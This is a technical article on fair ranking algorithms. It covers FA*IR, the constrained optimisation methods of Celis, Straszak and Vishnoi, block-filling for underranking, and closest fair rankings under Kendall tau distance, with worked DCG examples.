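FA\*IR is guaranteed to succeed if each group has at least k members. If a group has fewer, the top of the list still passes the test, but the rest may not. For the forty XING economists, a 40% target and the uncorrected table would require a twelfth woman at place 39. The pool has eleven women, so the list could comply only up to place 38.

When the protected people run out, Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.postprocessing.fair_topk.transformer* fills the remaining places with unprotected people. If both groups run out, it returns a shorter list. A reader can't tell from the order alone where the guarantee ended.

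The original team's software, FairSearch, provides FA\*IR as Python and Java libraries and as an Elasticsearch plugin. As Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues describe in *FAIRSEARCH*, the plugin lets Elasticsearch run an ordinary search. It then looks for a stored minimum table with the requested length, target and significance level, computes one if necessary, and re-ranks the results. FairSearch also includes DELTR, which penalises unequal exposure while a ranking model is being trained. LensKit, a toolkit for recommender systems, also offers FA\*IR for one protected group.

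The FairSearch plugin's page gives instructions for Elasticsearch 6.2.4, a version from 2018. Its sample query retrieves 25 results and re-ranks the same 25, with women as the protected group and a 50% target. Used this way, FA\*IR can change the order of the results but not who appears among them. If only three of the 25 results are women, the re-ranker will run out of women, however many rank lower in the search. To give FA\*IR a choice of whom to include, the system has to retrieve more results than it shows.

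## Constrained ranking as an optimisation problem

FA\*IR guarantees the best list only for a single protected group with minimums. *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) poses a broader problem. The aim is to find the list with the greatest total value when any number of groups can have a minimum and a maximum in every prefix, and an item can belong to several groups. The difficulty depends mainly on how the groups overlap. A few lines of code solve the simplest versions, but for the hardest there is no known fast way even to check whether a compliant list exists.

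### The model

A list of k places draws on a pool of n items. W(i, j) is the value that item i adds in place j. With DCG, for example, this is the item's discounted score. The user also supplies the constraint table, L and U. The task is to

maximise the sum of W(i, j) over the items on the list,

subject to L_G(h) ≤ items from G in the first h places ≤ U_G(h), for every G and h.

Without the table, this is the assignment problem, which standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm solve quickly. With DCG, sorting by score is enough.

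W(i, j) depends on item i and its position j but not on the other items, so the model can't account for a search result being worth less when a nearly identical one is ranked above it. Celis and colleagues left values that depend on other items to future work.

### Monotonicity and the Monge condition

Most of their algorithms need two conditions on the values. Monotonicity means that a better item is worth at least as much as a worse item in the same place, and that no item loses value by moving up. The Monge condition means that, for any two items and two places, putting the better item in the higher place is worth at least as much in total as the reverse.

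With DCG, the items that score 10 and 6 have these values in first and fourth place:

| Item | Place 1 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | 4.31 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.58 |

The pair is worth 10.00 + 2.58 = 12.58 with the 10 on top and 6.00 + 4.31 = 10.31 with the 6 on top.

DCG always meets both conditions. Let a and b be two scores, with a the higher, and let f(j) = 1/log₂(j+1) be the weight of place j. The gain from ranking the better item higher is

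(a − b) · (f(higher place) − f(lower place)).

Neither factor can be negative, so neither can the product. This holds for any weights that never increase down the list.

Values can be monotone and still break the Monge condition. Suppose a famous brand is worth 10 in first place and 9 in second, because shoppers look for it wherever it is, while an unknown brand is worth 8 in first place and 2 in second. The famous brand is worth more in either place. But putting it first gives a total of 12, and putting the unknown brand first gives 17, so sorting by quality does not maximise the total even without group constraints.

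### The greedy algorithm for maximums

If each item belongs to at most one group and the table has only maximums, a greedy algorithm finds the best list. It works from the top of the list down, filling each place with the most valuable remaining item that keeps every group within its maximums.

Comparing the greedy list with any optimal list shows why this works. We can assume the optimal list ranks better items first within each group, because swapping two members of the same group leaves every count unchanged. At the highest place where the two lists differ, the greedy list has an item X and the optimal list has an item Y. The greedy algorithm could also have chosen Y there, so X must be at least as good.

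Swapping X and Y in the best list moves X up and Y down. If X wasn't on that list, it replaces Y. The Monge condition and monotonicity ensure that the total value doesn't fall. X's group now has one more member in the prefixes between the two places, but the greedy algorithm had already checked that the group's maximums allow this. No other member of the group can be in between, because X was the best one left. Y's group has fewer members in those prefixes, which can't break a maximum. Repeating the swap turns the best list into the greedy list without lowering the total value.

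The algorithm fails only if no compliant list exists. If it can't fill place h, every group has either reached its maximum for that prefix or run out of members. The h − 1 items already placed are therefore the most that any choice of items could supply for that prefix.

### FA\*IR as a special case

When two groups together cover the whole pool, a minimum for one sets a maximum for the other. Requiring at least x protected items in the first h places is the same as allowing at most h − x unprotected items there. Any table of minimums, maximums or both for two such groups can therefore be rewritten using only maximums.

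In the six-item example, FA\*IR's uncorrected table at a 70% target required one protected item in the first two places and two in the first four, which produced the list 10, 6, 9, 5. Expressed as maximums, the same table allows at most one unprotected item in the first two places and at most two in the first four. The greedy algorithm therefore skips the 9 when filling second place and the 8 when filling fourth, and builds the same list.

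Any compliant list must include both protected items, so its best unprotected items are the 10 and the 9. If each group stays in score order, these four items can form six lists:

| List | Protected items in the first two places | DCG |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 6, 5 | 0 (not allowed) | 20.83 |
| 10, 6, 9, 5 | 1 | 20.44 |
| 10, 6, 5, 9 | 1 | 20.16 |
| 6, 10, 9, 5 | 1 | 18.96 |
| 6, 10, 5, 9 | 1 | 18.69 |
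| 6, 5, 10, 9 | 2 | 18.03 |

The greedy list loses 9.9% of the score order's DCG, and no compliant list loses less.

FA\*IR's rule for one protected group is equivalent to this greedy algorithm. FA\*IR therefore achieves the highest DCG that its table allows, although Zehlike and colleagues designed it to limit individual losses. In their 2017 experiments, no other reordering could have passed the same table with a higher NDCG.

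### The linear programme

Celis and colleagues also studied the problem as a linear programme, which maximises a linear total under linear constraints. This required letting an item occupy fractions of several places, such as half of first place and half of fourth. Standard solvers handle linear programmes quickly and can always find an optimum at a corner of the feasible region, the set of solutions that meet the constraints.

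The risk is that the best corner is a fractional solution, which isn't a usable ranking. Their example has four items, A to D, and allows at most one of A and B in the first two places. This fractional solution is a corner:

| Item | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| B | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| C | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| D | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

The table is an even mix of the rankings A, B, C, D and C, D, B, A. The ranking A, B, C, D breaks the rule because it puts both A and B in the top two, but the average of the two rankings complies. No mix of compliant rankings gives the same table.

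With arbitrary values, such a corner can be worth more than every compliant ranking. Suppose A in first place and B in second are worth 2 each, the other six cells marked ½ are worth 1 each, and the rest are worth 0. The fractional solution is then worth 5, while the best compliant ranking is worth 4.

Celis and colleagues prove that when the values are monotone and meet the Monge condition, some optimal solution is always an actual ranking, with no item split between positions. Suppose a solution puts half of item A in fourth place and half of B, a worse item from the same group, in second. Swapping these halves leaves the group's count unchanged in every prefix and can't lower the value. Once no such swap is left within any group, an item that is still split gives its group a fractional count in some prefixes. The maximums are whole numbers, so the group is below its maximum in those prefixes,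 and a little more of the item can move up without lowering the value.

The proof covers disjoint groups with maximums only. Celis and colleagues left open whether it extends to tables with both kinds of bound.

### Minimum-cost flow for both kinds of bound

With three or more groups, a minimum for group A becomes a maximum for all the other groups combined. This combined group overlaps with each of them, so the constrained groups are no longer separate. The greedy argument also fails, because moving Y down can leave its group below a minimum.

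A greedy algorithm can miss the ranking with the highest DCG, even if it checks that each choice leaves a way to satisfy the constraints. Suppose a red item scores 10, a blue item 4 and a green item 3, and the constraints bar red from first place and require a green item in the first two. The algorithm starts with blue, the highest-scoring item allowed in first place. Green must then come second and red third, for a DCG of 10.89. Starting with green allows red in second place and blue in third, for a DCG of 11.31.

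Celis and colleagues solve the problem for disjoint groups by turning it into a minimum-cost flow problem, in which units travel through a network at the lowest total cost. Each unit represents one item. Every group has a chain of links, one for each place in the ranking. The group's items enter at the bottom of the chain and move up until they reach their places, where they leave. Each place can take only one item.

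Link h in a group's chain carries every item from the group that will be placed in the first h places, so the number of items on the link is the group's count in those places. Limiting the link's capacity to U enforces the maximum. To enforce the minimum, the first L items on each link receive a bonus larger than any possible gain in value, so the minimum-cost flow meets all the minimums if that is possible.

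The cost of each link is the negative of the value an item gains by moving up one place. In a four-place list under DCG, an item with a score of 10 gains 4.31 by reaching fourth place, then 0.69, 1.31 and 3.69 from the next three steps, which adds up to 10, its value in first place. The Monge condition ensures that a better item gains at least as much from each step as a worse one, so the flow can be converted back into a ranking with each group in order of quality.

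The 2018 conference version by Celis and colleagues states this result for arbitrary values, but their full version limits it to values that meet both conditions.

The flow method takes a number of steps proportional to k²·n·log n, while the greedy algorithm needs about n + k·g for g groups. For a pool of 1,000, a list of 25 and three groups, that is roughly six million steps for the flow method and one thousand for the greedy algorithm, ignoring constant factors. Both are manageable for one list, but the difference would matter for a search engine that answers thousands of queries a second.

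### Overlapping groups

A person can be both a woman and under 25. Suppose a two-place shortlist must include at least one woman and at least one person under 25, and there are four candidates:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Man, 25 or over | 10 |
| Woman, 25 or over | 9 |
| Man, under 25 | 8 |
| Woman, under 25 | 1 |

The greedy algorithm takes the older man first. Only the young woman can then meet both requirements, which gives a DCG of 10.63. Ranking the older woman first and the young man second would give 14.05.

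Celis and colleagues solve such cases exactly with dynamic programming, which builds the solution from solutions to smaller problems. Two items have the same type if they belong to exactly the same groups. The example has four types. For a given number of items of each type, the best list contains the highest-scoring items of that type, so the algorithm only needs to track how many of each type it has placed so far.

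For each combination of counts, the algorithm checks the table to see whether the combination complies. If it does, the algorithm tries each type in the last place, adds that item's value to the best total for the shorter list, and keeps the highest result. In the example, one older woman and one young man total 9 + 8/log₂(3) = 14.05 in one order and 8 + 9/log₂(3) = 13.68 in the other. The algorithm keeps 14.05, which is also the highest total among the combinations that comply.

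With q types and a list of k places, there are up to about k^q combinations. Two genders and three age bands make six types, so a list of 25 places has about 736,000 combinations, which a computer handles easily. *Multi-Attribute Group Fairness in k-NN Queries on Vector Databases* (On, Schieber and Basu Roy, 2026) gives an example with three genders, six ethnic groups and three age bands, which make 54 types. A list of 25 places would then have more than 10²⁰ combinations.

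Another option is to set bounds only for the types, such as women under 25. Zehlike and colleagues note in their survey that bounds can apply to intersections of groups. The types never overlap, so the flow method applies. But with 54 types and 25 places, the average type is due less than half a place, so its minimum rounds down to zero.

### Why three attributes make the problem hard

In this pool of four, suppose a two-place list must include one person of each gender, one from each age band, and one local and one outside candidate:

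| Candidate | Gender | Age | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | Under 25 | Local |
| 2 | Woman | 25 or over | Outside |
| 3 | Man | Under 25 | Outside |
| 4 | Man | 25 or over | Local |

Every category has two candidates, and for any two of the three attributes, some pair of candidates balances both. Candidates 1 and 4, for example, balance gender and age. But the two candidates in every pair share a category in one attribute, so no pair balances all three. Checking each group's size, or even checking the attributes two at a time, doesn't reveal that all three can't be balanced together.

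Deciding whether any compliant list exists is NP-hard once items can belong to three groups, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Celis and colleagues prove this by turning a known hard problem into a ranking problem, and On and colleagues give a short version of the proof for choosing an unordered set. The short version uses three-dimensional matching, an NP-complete problem. The input is a collection of triples, each with one element from set X, one from Y and one from Z, and the task is to decide whether some of the triples cover every element exactly once. Each triple becomes a candidate with three attributes, and the constraints require exactly one candidate for each attribute value. A compliant set exists exactly when a matching does, so a fast test for compliant sets would also be a fast test for matchings. This proof needs only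 one prefix and does not depend on the order of the list.

When candidates have two attributes, On and colleagues find the best set in polynomial time with minimum-cost flow. If the attributes are gender and age band, each candidate is a link between a gender and an age band, and the required counts set how much flow enters and leaves. This solves the problem for a single set. Celis and colleagues had left open whether a fast algorithm exists for bounds on every prefix when items can belong to two groups.

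Besides overlap, unrelated constraints on different prefixes can also make the problem hard. Ando and Yokoi note that finding a compliant ranking is already NP-hard with three such prefixes. A related task is to choose the weights in a scoring formula so that its top k complies. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) shows that this is NP-hard with many protected groups, even if the formula has only two weights.

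NP-hardness describes how the worst cases grow as groups are added, but particular cases can still be easy. If the number of types is fixed, the dynamic programme runs in time polynomial in the size of the pool.

### Approximation and its limits

For cases too large to solve exactly, Celis and colleagues offer a fast approximation for tables with only maximums. Let Δ be the largest number of groups that any item belongs to. The algorithm has two phases:

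1. Go through all pairs of an item and a place, from the most valuable down. Put the item in the place if both are free and no maximum would break.
2. Fill any gaps with unused items, this time checking the maximums against the newly added items only.

The first phase achieves at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best possible value. Each placement can displace at most Δ + 2 placements from the best list: one in the same position, one of the same item, and one for each of the item's groups. The algorithm considers the most valuable placements first, so no displaced placement is worth more than the new one. The guarantee is 25% of the best value when Δ is 2 and 20% when Δ is 3.

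Each phase satisfies the maximums separately, so the combined ranking can include up to twice the maximum from a group. A group limited to half of every prefix could therefore fill the whole list without violating the guarantee. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints can lose all effect, but they expect better results in practice because the worst cases require valuable items that belong to many groups.

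The second phase also requires that, for every place, at least k items belong only to groups whose maximum rises at that place. This condition fails for a very common table of maximums, although Celis and colleagues say it is almost never a problem in practice because pools are much larger than lists. If men and women each have a maximum of half of every prefix, rounded up, both maximums rise only at odd-numbered places. When everyone in the pool is a man or a woman, nobody qualifies for place 2, however large the pool. A compliant list is easy to make by alternating men and women, but the theorem doesn't cover this table. The condition is easier to meet in web search, where many pages may belong to no group.

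Celis and colleagues prove that, even when the condition holds, it is NP-hard to guarantee a value within a factor of order Δ/log Δ of the best. Their algorithm's factor of Δ + 2 is close to this limit as Δ grows. The comparison is loose, however, because the hardness result concerns lists that obey the table, while the algorithm's lists can exceed the maximums.

Without the condition, the problem remains hard even if violations are allowed. For any constant c, it is NP-hard to distinguish a table of constraints that some ranking satisfies from one that every ranking violates by more than a factor of c.

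### Exact solutions in practice

*Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) used integer programming instead. An integer programme is a linear programme whose variables must be whole numbers, and solving one can take exponential time in the worst case. On the paper's data, standard solvers finished every case within a few minutes.

Their larger dataset had 5,110 people from an American survey of medical care, whom they ranked by number of medical visits. They set minimums in every prefix for eight racial groups and two age groups. For lists of 20 to 100 people, the minimums reduced the sum of scores by 28% to 34%. In a ranking of computer science departments by size and region, the reduction was 11% to 20%. These losses are much larger than most in the FA\*IR experiments, although Yang and colleagues measured the plain sum of scores, which is more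 sensitive than NDCG to who is on the list.

They also found a side effect that can't arise with a single protected group. In a small example, a committee of four needs two men, two women and at least one White, one Black and one Asian member. These are six of the twelve candidates:

| Candidate | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | White man | 99 |
| B | White man | 98 |
| C | White woman | 96 |
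| E | Black man | 91 |
| G | Black woman | 90 |
| K | Asian woman | 86 |

The committee of A, B, G and K has the highest total, 373 points. It includes the best man and the best White candidate but leaves out the best woman and the best Black and Asian candidates. The committee of A, C, E and K scores one point less but includes the best man, woman, White candidate and Black candidate.

This happens because one person can meet two minimums. Choosing a Black woman and an Asian woman leaves two places for high-scoring White men. In the medical data, the lowest-scoring member chosen from some groups had less than a tenth of the score of the best member left out. Young people and American Indians fared worst. Yang and colleagues added constraints to spread this unfairness more evenly, which reduced the list's total score by a further 1% to 7%.

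A minimum near the top can have a similar effect. Suppose the committee is a ranked list and its first two places must include a woman. The best order of A, B, G and K is then A, G, B, K, with a DCG of 241.8. The more balanced committee, A, C, E, K, now also has the higher value, with a DCG of 242.1.

### Nested groups

Ando and Yokoi show that a greedy method is exact for disjoint or nested groups, with minimums and maximums on several prefixes, if the bounds are compatible. Nested groups may overlap only when one contains the other, as a continent contains its countries. For each constrained prefix, the method goes down the original ranking and keeps every item that still leaves a way to meet that prefix's bounds. When the bounds are compatible, each prefix's chosen set contains the sets for all shorter prefixes, so the method lists the shortest prefix's items first, then the items each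 longer prefix adds.

They aimed to stay as close as possible to the original order, but their proof also covers total value. It shows that a series of swaps, each putting a worse item above a better one, leads from the greedy ranking to any other compliant ranking. If the values meet both conditions, no such swap can raise the total.

For nested groups, bounds always meet the condition if they grow in proportion to the length of the prefix, rounded down. A minimum of two in the first five places would become four in the first ten. For disjoint groups, a minimum may grow more slowly than this proportional rate but not faster. A minimum of zero in one prefix must therefore stay at zero in the next. This excludes the example with the red, blue and green items, where the greedy choice was wrong, and many tables with rounded minimums on every prefix, because those often start at zero. The condition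 is sufficient but not necessary, so the greedy method can still be exact for some of these tables.

Gorantla and colleagues also handle nested groups in their 2023 sampling method, and leave arbitrary overlaps as an open question.

### The table and the group labels

Celis and colleagues let the user choose the constraint table because fairness can mean different things in different settings. The choice of table often matters more than the algorithm. The tables applied so far to the six-item example reduce its DCG by between 2% and 16%, and each reduction is the smallest possible under its table.

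Celis and colleagues accept the cost to individual fairness for web pages but say that ranking people may call for further thought.

The algorithms also need group labels, which platforms often have to guess from names or photographs. Mehrotra and Vishnoi tested the effect of wrong labels in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022). In a simulation that ranked 25 of 500 items, 40% of the items labelled as minority and 10% of those labelled as majority had the wrong label. On a scale where 1 means equal representation throughout, the list without constraints scored about 0.75. Enforcing strict bounds with the greedy algorithm of Celis and colleagues lowered the score to 0.68 or less.

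Their alternative uses the probability that each item belongs to each group. It applies the maximums, with some slack, to the expected number of items from each group, then solves a linear programme and rounds the solution to an actual ranking. In the same simulation it scored about 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the utility. It also allows groups to overlap.

In theory, its relative violation of a maximum U shrinks roughly as 1/√U, while the approximation by Celis and colleagues allows violations of a factor of two for any U. No method can do much better when labels are uncertain. If every item is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, the items in the first two places belong to the same group half the time, whatever the ranking.

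The formal guarantee is weak for short lists, though. Mehrotra and Vishnoi set the slack at 12·log(2kg/δ)/√U, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 25 places, two groups with a maximum of half each, and δ = 10%, the slack is about 23 at the last place, which would allow far more items than the list can hold. Their simulations got good results with a much smaller slack, 1/(20√U), or about 1.4% in this example, which the theorem doesn't cover.

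## Quotas in every block and how far an item can fall

FA\*IR can move a person down hundreds of places with hardly any loss of NDCG. The constrained ranking of Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi doesn't limit such drops either, because it maximises total value. In 2020, Gorantla and colleagues proposed a method that limits how far any item can fall and keeps each group's share of every block between a minimum and a maximum. They had in mind recruitment, school admissions and healthcare, where one person's loss can matter more than an average. They also feared that a correction for minority groups could backfire if people saw it as unfair on grounds of merit.

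### Underranking and precision

Underranking is the largest factor by which re-ranking multiplies any item's original rank. If the underranking is 1.5, an item that was tenth falls no lower than fifteenth.

In the six-item example, FA\*IR's top four at a 70% target were 10, 6, 9, 5. Adding the two leftover items gives the full ranking 10, 6, 9, 5, 8, 7:

| Item | Original rank | New rank | Factor |
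|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

The 8 has the largest factor, so the underranking is 5/3.

Because underranking is a ratio, it is strictest at the top. A fall from first to third is a factor of 3, while a fall from place 600 to place 919 is a factor of only 1.53. If the underranking is below 2, the first item can't move down. The measure doesn't use scores, so it includes falls behind items of nearly equal quality, which FA\*IR's loss in points misses. But it also assumes the original order is correct, and Gorantla and colleagues accept that a true order of merit may be debatable or unavailable.

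Low underranking keeps many of the original top items near the top. Precision at K here means the number of original top K items that remain in the top K. If the underranking is γ, this number is at least K/γ, rounded down, because the first K/γ items can't fall below place K. With an underranking of 5/3, at least six of the original top ten stay in the top ten. In the six-item ranking, only the 10 and the 9 remain in the top four, which is exactly the guaranteed minimum for K = 4.

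The reverse isn't true. If the first item falls to tenth and the next nine each move up one place, all ten stay in the top ten, but the underranking is 10.

### Why a high NDCG can hide a large fall

Gorantla and colleagues compare two re-ranked lists with scores that start at 1 and drop by 0.01 per place. One list has equal numbers from two groups, and the other is 25% A and 75% B. The second has the higher NDCG but the worse underranking. A twelve-item version, constructed here from the same scores and shares, shows how this can happen:

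| | Equal groups | One quarter A |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | AAAAAABBBBBB | AAABBBBBBBBB |
| After re-ranking | ABABABABABAB | ABBBABBBABBB |
| NDCG | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Largest fall in proportion | 6th to 11th | 3rd to 9th |
| Underranking | 1.83 | 3.00 |

In the second list, the item that was third has a score of 0.98 and now ranks below six items with scores from 0.92 to 0.97. NDCG barely changes because those scores are so close. Only two items fall in that list, compared with five in the first. This difference affects NDCG, which adds up all the changes, but not underranking, which depends only on the worst one.

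### The fall that no method can avoid

Suppose groups A and B must each hold 40% to 60% of every block of ten, and the original ranking puts all of group A first. A block can take at most six A items. Group A's maximum is six, and group B's minimum reserves the other four places anyway. At least one of the first seven items therefore has to leave the first block, so it lands in place 11 or lower. The same count works further down:

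| Original top items, all from A | Blocks they can fill | One of them lands no higher than | Factor at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1, with one left over | 11 | 1.57 |
| 31 | 5, with one left over | 51 | 1.65 |
| 301 | 50, with one left over | 501 | 1.66 |

The factor approaches 10/6, or about 1.67.

For the general bound, let s be the largest share of a block that a group can hold under the quotas, and put all n of its members at the top of the original ranking. If the underranking is γ, all n must still be in the first γn places. When those places divide evenly into blocks, they can contain at most s·γ·n members of the group. So s·γ·n must be at least n, and

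γ ≥ 1/s.

The worst case uses the group with the smallest s. That value of s is either the lowest maximum share or the share left after setting aside every group's minimum except the smallest, whichever is less. The proof chooses a list whose length suits γ, so the theorem means no factor below 1/s works for every list. A particular list can do slightly better, as the table shows, and a list that already meets the quotas doesn't have to change.

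More groups make the bound worse. Three groups that must each hold 30% to 40% of every block give a factor of 2.5, and five groups with a maximum of 20% each give a factor of 5. For one protected group with a minimum share p and no other limits, the same count gives a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is 1.43 at 30% and 2 at 50%.

### The block-filling algorithm

The algorithm reserves room for the quotas before it knows which items will need it:

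1. Calculate b, the number of items that each block can take in their original order. It is the smaller of two numbers: the lowest maximum, and the places left after reserving every minimum except the smallest.
2. Spread the list out. The first b items go at the top of the first block, the next b at the top of the second, and so on. Each block now ends with a gap.
3. Fill the empty places from the top down with items from further down the list. For each place, take the next item whose group is still below its minimum in that block. Once the block meets all its minimums, take the next item whose group is below its maximum.
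4. When this is no longer possible, close any remaining gaps by moving the items below them up.

With blocks of ten and quotas of 40% to 60%, b is 6. The seventh item starts the second block, in place 11, and the thirteenth starts the third, in place 21.

The six-item example works with blocks of three if each group must hold between one and two places in every block. Then b is 2:

| Stage | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
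|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 10, 9, 8 | 7, 6, 5 | |
| Spread out | 10, 9, – | 8, 7, – | 6, 5, – |
| Gaps filled | 10, 9, 6 | 8, 7, 5 | |

The first gap needs a protected item, so the algorithm skips the 8 and the 7 and puts the 6 there. It then fills the second gap with the 5. The 8 falls from third to fourth, an underranking of 1.33, which is within the guarantee of 1.5 for these quotas.

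Step 2 gives that guarantee. With blocks of B places, fewer than j/b blocks lie above the one containing item j, and each has B − b empty places. Spreading the list therefore moves the item no lower than place j·B/b. Steps 3 and 4 only move items up, so no item falls further.

The quotas can also be met. No group can exceed its maximum after step 2, because b is no larger than the lowest maximum. The gap is large enough for any missing minimums, even if all b items come from one group. If step 3 takes an item from a later block, that block gains an empty place, so it still has enough room.

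When the quotas are whole numbers of places, B/b equals the lower bound 1/s, so no other method can guarantee a smaller fall under the same block quotas. But the first b items never move. With quotas of 40% to 60% and blocks of ten, a recruiter who stops after six profiles sees the original top six, even if they all belong to one group.

### Looser guarantees for moving windows

To keep each group's count within limits in every window of k consecutive places as well, Gorantla and colleagues run the algorithm with smaller blocks of εk/2 places, where ε is a tolerance. Each window then covers some blocks completely and at most two partly. The complete blocks meet their quotas. The partial ones can push a group's count outside the window's limits, but the count stays between (1 − ε) times the minimum and (1 + ε) times the maximum.

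Very small blocks would reduce ε, but rounding would then leave too little room between the minimums and maximums. For two groups with quotas of 40% to 60%, the theorem requires ε to be at least 22/k. In windows of ten, that is 2.2, which leaves no minimum. In windows of 100, it is 0.22, so a group could have 32 to 73 places instead of 40 to 60. The theorem's underranking factor also rises, to 1.96.

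A block size that avoids rounding gives a better result. With blocks of ten and four to six items from each group, a window of 100 contains at least nine complete blocks. The other ten places could all go to one group, so each group has between 36 and 64 places in the window. The underranking guarantee remains 1.67.

For both blocks and windows, the quota guarantee holds only up to the point in the list where a group could run out of members. In the six-item example, the first block could use both protected items without exceeding the maximum of two, so the theorem covers only that block, although the second block also meets its quotas here. The limit on underranking holds for the whole list, whatever the group sizes.

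### The German credit and COMPAS experiments

In experiments run in 2020, Gorantla and colleagues ranked 1,000 German adults by credit score, with people under 25 or under 35 as the protected group. They also ranked nearly 7,000 defendants in the COMPAS data from lowest to highest predicted risk of reoffending, with women or African Americans as the protected group. In each test they set the protected group's minimum at its share of the data and then raised or lowered it. For women in the COMPAS data, the minimum ranged from 15 percentage points below that share to 20 above.

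They compared the block-filling algorithm with FA\*IR and with the dynamic programme of Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, and measured representation, underranking and NDCG in the top 20, 40 and 100. Stricter minimums worsened underranking when they required more protected people near the top. They found the same trade-off between representation and underranking when they enforced quotas for three age groups in the credit data.

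The dynamic programme achieved about the same representation as block filling but had worse underranking. The difference in underranking was large in the COMPAS test by race, where the two methods had almost the same NDCG. FA\*IR generally had similar underranking to block filling but lower representation. In the COMPAS test by race, its underranking looked better than block filling's, but it left the protected group well below the minimum.

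Block filling was also the fastest. On the credit data, it averaged 1.1 seconds for a list of 100, compared with 3.0 for FA\*IR and 11 for the dynamic programme. For a list of 1,000, the times were 1.8, 3.5 and 301 seconds. According to the project's code repository, *Underranking and group fairness*, the researchers extended existing FA\*IR code and wrote the dynamic programme themselves, so the times partly reflect differences in implementation. The comparison also omits the greedy algorithm of Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, which solves this two-group problem exactly and much faster than their dynamic programme.

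### Different requirements for each method

Each method had to meet a different requirement, which explains much of the result. The dynamic programme had a minimum in every prefix, rounded up. Even a 15% minimum then requires a protected person in first place, so an unprotected person who was first must fall to second, a factor of 2. Block filling used k = 100 and ε = 0.4, which means blocks of twenty, and had to meet its minimum only by the end of each block. These factors follow from the settings, with each minimum equal to the group's share of the data:

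| Protected group | Minimum | Required in each block of 20 | Largest factor possible with block filling | Factor for an unprotected leader with rounded-up prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 15% | 3 | 1.18 | At least 2 |
| Women | 19% | 4 | 1.25 | At least 2 |
| African Americans | 55% | 11 | 2.22 | At least 3 |

FA\*IR had the loosest requirement. At a 15% target, its uncorrected table requires one protected person in the first twenty places, while block filling requires three.

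The researchers also reversed the rankings, so that the protected groups were over-represented and needed maximums instead. Block filling again had lower underranking than the dynamic programme, but rounding again put the dynamic programme at a disadvantage. A 15% maximum in every prefix, rounded down, keeps people under 25 out of the first six places, so one who was originally first must fall to seventh or lower.

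Rounding the prefix minimums down would have made the first comparison fairer. Gorantla and colleagues write that methods with prefix constraints had no comparable guarantees on underranking, but a short calculation gives one for a single protected group with only a minimum. The greedy algorithm moves a protected item ahead of a higher-scoring one only when the table requires it. Suppose this pushes the m-th unprotected item down to place i. At most p·i protected items can then be above it, so i ≤ m + p·i, and therefore i ≤ m/(1 − p). The item's original rank was at least m, so its factor is at most 1/(1 − p). Block filling has the same limit when its quotas are whole numbers.

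The two methods can still produce very different lists. With a 15% minimum and an original ranking that puts all the unprotected people first, the rounded-down prefix rule puts protected people in places 7, 14 and 20, while block filling puts them in places 18, 19 and 20. In both lists, the person who falls from place 18 to place 21 has the largest factor in the first 21 places. The prefix rule therefore represents protected people better near the top without a larger worst-case fall. The advantage of block filling is that its guarantee covers several groups with both minimums and maximums.

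The 2020 tests couldn't show this weakness clearly because places 20, 40 and 100 are all the ends of blocks. The separate tests of places 1 to 20, 21 to 60 and 61 to 100 have the same problem. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2022) compared block filling with randomised methods at every prefix, using the German credit data and scores from a 2009 entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, where 25% of the students were women. Block filling had very high NDCG but very low representation of the protected group in short prefixes, because it placed most protected people towards the end of the list.

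## The compliant ranking closest to the original order

Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order. In the six-item example, the ranking 10, 6, 9, 5, 8, 7 is at distance five from the original order, because the 6 overtakes the 9, the 8 and the 7, and the 5 overtakes the 8 and the 7. Unlike DCG, Kendall tau distance doesn't need scores, which a committee that only ranks its applicants doesn't have and a platform may not trust. Underranking also needs only the original order, but it records only the worst fall, while Kendall tau distance counts every reversed pair.

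The closest fair ranking is the one that meets the bounds with the smallest distance from the original, measured by the number of pairs whose order is reversed. Moving an item above a slightly better one counts as much as moving it above a much better one, which is reasonable when nobody knows how far apart the items are. But swapping the first two items also counts only as much as swapping the last two, although readers look mostly at the top.

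### Bounds on one prefix

When the bounds apply only to the first k places, Chakraborty and colleagues find the closest ranking with a greedy rule:

1. From each group, take as many of its highest-ranked items as its minimum requires.
2. Go down the original ranking and add more items until there are k, skipping any whose group has reached its maximum.
3. Put the chosen items first and the others after them, keeping the original order within each part.

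Ando and Yokoi give a formula that explains why this works:

distance = sum of the chosen items' original ranks − k(k+1)/2

The chosen items move up into places 1 to k, and each passes one unchosen item for every place it gains. The total distance is therefore the sum of their original ranks minus the sum of their new ranks, and the new ranks always add up to k(k+1)/2. Suppose the top four of the six-item example must include both protected items. The rule chooses the 10, 9, 6 and 5, whose original ranks of 1, 2, 5 and 6 add up to 14. Their new ranks, 1 to 4, add up to 10, so the distance is 4. Choosing the 8 instead of the 9 would make it 5.

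So the task is to choose k items with the smallest sum of ranks, and the greedy rule does this in time proportional to the length of the list.

### Bounds on several prefixes

With several prefixes, the total distance from the original order is no longer the sum of the distances each prefix would require on its own, because an item that moves up to satisfy the bounds on the top two has already passed some of the items it would have had to pass to enter the top four.

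Wei and colleagues studied the strictest case in 2022, in which each group's count up to every place in the ranking must equal its proportional share, rounded up or down. For two groups, they found the closest ranking with a greedy method. For more groups, they gave an exact dynamic programming method whose running time roughly doubles with each extra group. They left open whether a fast exact method exists for any number of groups.

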